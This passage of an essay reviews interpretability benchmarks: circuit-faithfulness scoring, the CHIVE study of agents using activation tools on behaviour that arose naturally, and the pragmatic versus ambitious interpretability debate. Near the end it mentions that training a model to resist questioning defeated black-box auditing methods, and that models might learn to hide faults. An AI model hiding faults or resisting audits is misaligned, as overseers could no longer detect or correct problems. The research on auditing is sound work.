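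The new tasks also showed a limit of small models. GPT-2 small, the model in which many published circuits were found, answered only 6 percent of the color questions correctly, compared with 92 to 100 percent for the three larger models. Even a good explanation of GPT-2 small therefore cannot show how a model answers such questions correctly.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. If $m(C)$ is the logit difference when only the circuit works normally, $m(N)$ is that of the whole network, and $m(\varnothing)$ is what remains when every part is ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is

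$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

If the circuit scores 3, the full network 4 and the baseline 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.75, meaning it recovers three-quarters of the behavior. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that make the network worse. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores, each calculated over circuits of many sizes. One rewards high faithfulness. The other penalizes any distance from 1, so it suits people who want to explain everything the network does, including its mistakes.

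In the other part, methods must find where the model stores a given variable that matters for the task. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples with known values of the variable to find directions in the model's activity that represent it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual dimensions of the model's hidden vectors, which need no extra training. This was a poor result for one of the field's most popular tools, which is meant to find more meaningful units than those dimensions.

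*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported notable gains in both parts of a follow-up competition later that year, so the benchmark seems to have helped researchers improve their methods. But only the test questions were hidden. Entrants were given the task and the variable, so the benchmark does not test whether anyone can form a hypothesis, and the method that did best is the one that most depends on researchers specifying what to look for. There was also no black-box baseline, because outputs alone cannot show where a model stores something.

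### Behaviors that nobody planted

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship program tested whether interpretability tools help explain behavior that arose naturally. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system in which AI agents look for surprising behavior in a language model and investigate its causes. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt and picks out anything unexpected. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming them should prevent the error.

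The hidden answer in this test is the result of each edit. Another agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use a tool that reads the target model's activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. Agents with any of these tools predicted no better than agents with only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent, and it didn't change after the researchers made several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

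The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, where the behavior had been deliberately trained into the model. That success did not carry over to behavior that arose naturally, even though the models were no larger than those in the games. Whether a fault was planted or arose naturally may therefore matter as much as network size when deciding how far a test result generalizes.

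The tools were of some use. For the coding error, one described the model as probably generating a random number between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the agent see that the parameter names had caused the error. But most of the tools' output was already visible in the transcript, and it almost never identified causes. The plots of Casper's image network didn't show causes either, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn went on to switch neurons off.

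The test also differs from the situations in which Anthropic most often uses such tools. Most of the tested behaviors were simple, and anyone could learn the true answer by editing the prompt and running the model again. When a model seems to be hiding something, there may be no clean edit to try. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable because nothing else gives evidence about internal states, but they recommend treating causal claims based on them as suggestive. This caution seems right, because the tools showed no benefit in a close substitute for real use.

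### How much understanding is enough

Results like these have contributed to a split over what the field should aim for. In March 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on it and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that years of effort had failed to give insight into AI behavior because the field rests on a mistaken assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes researchers giving up on a single master technique, "even if that technique was 'actually understanding things'", and later finding the field exciting again. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pragmatic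 interpretability, which judges methods by their performance on safety-related tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete account of the mechanism.

Pragmatists can point out that most questions about a model do not require a full explanation. Nicolson identified a carrot as the trigger without working out how the network recognizes carrots. Tests with known answers also reveal when a tool's output is plausible but wrong. In *AuditBench*, a technique for making models more honest led them to report faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. Without known answers, researchers might have mistaken those reports for discoveries. Researchers who spend years on a complete explanation get this kind of correction much less often.

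The best argument for the ambitious side is that the organizers of every one of these tests knew the answer in advance. They knew how many triggers there were, so they could count the ones that people missed, which nobody can do for a model in real use. If an auditor with partial tools finds nothing, the model may be fine, or it may have a fault that the tools do not cover. Only an explanation that accounts for all of the model's behavior could distinguish these cases, which is why the Alignment Research Center insists on completeness. Auditors cannot rely on black-box methods to fill the gap either. In the recreated auditing game, training the model to resist questioning was enough to defeat those methods, and future models may learn to hide things without anyone training them to.

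This argument shows why full understanding would be valuable, but not that it is possible. The Alignment Research Center could not fully explain a trained network with 432 weights, and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion. The pragmatic standard is therefore better for choosing tools to use now. Small networks have a modest role under that standard, since researchers have little need to extrapolate from them when they can plant a fault in a large model and see directly which tools find it.

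Small networks matter much more to the ambitious program. Nobody yet has a complete explanation of a large language model to check. A small network with a hidden rule is one of the few cases where researchers can test whether they can explain a network completely without knowing the answer beforehand. Success would not show that the same is possible for a model with 70 billion weights, but repeated failure on networks with a few hundred weights would be a good reason to doubt it.
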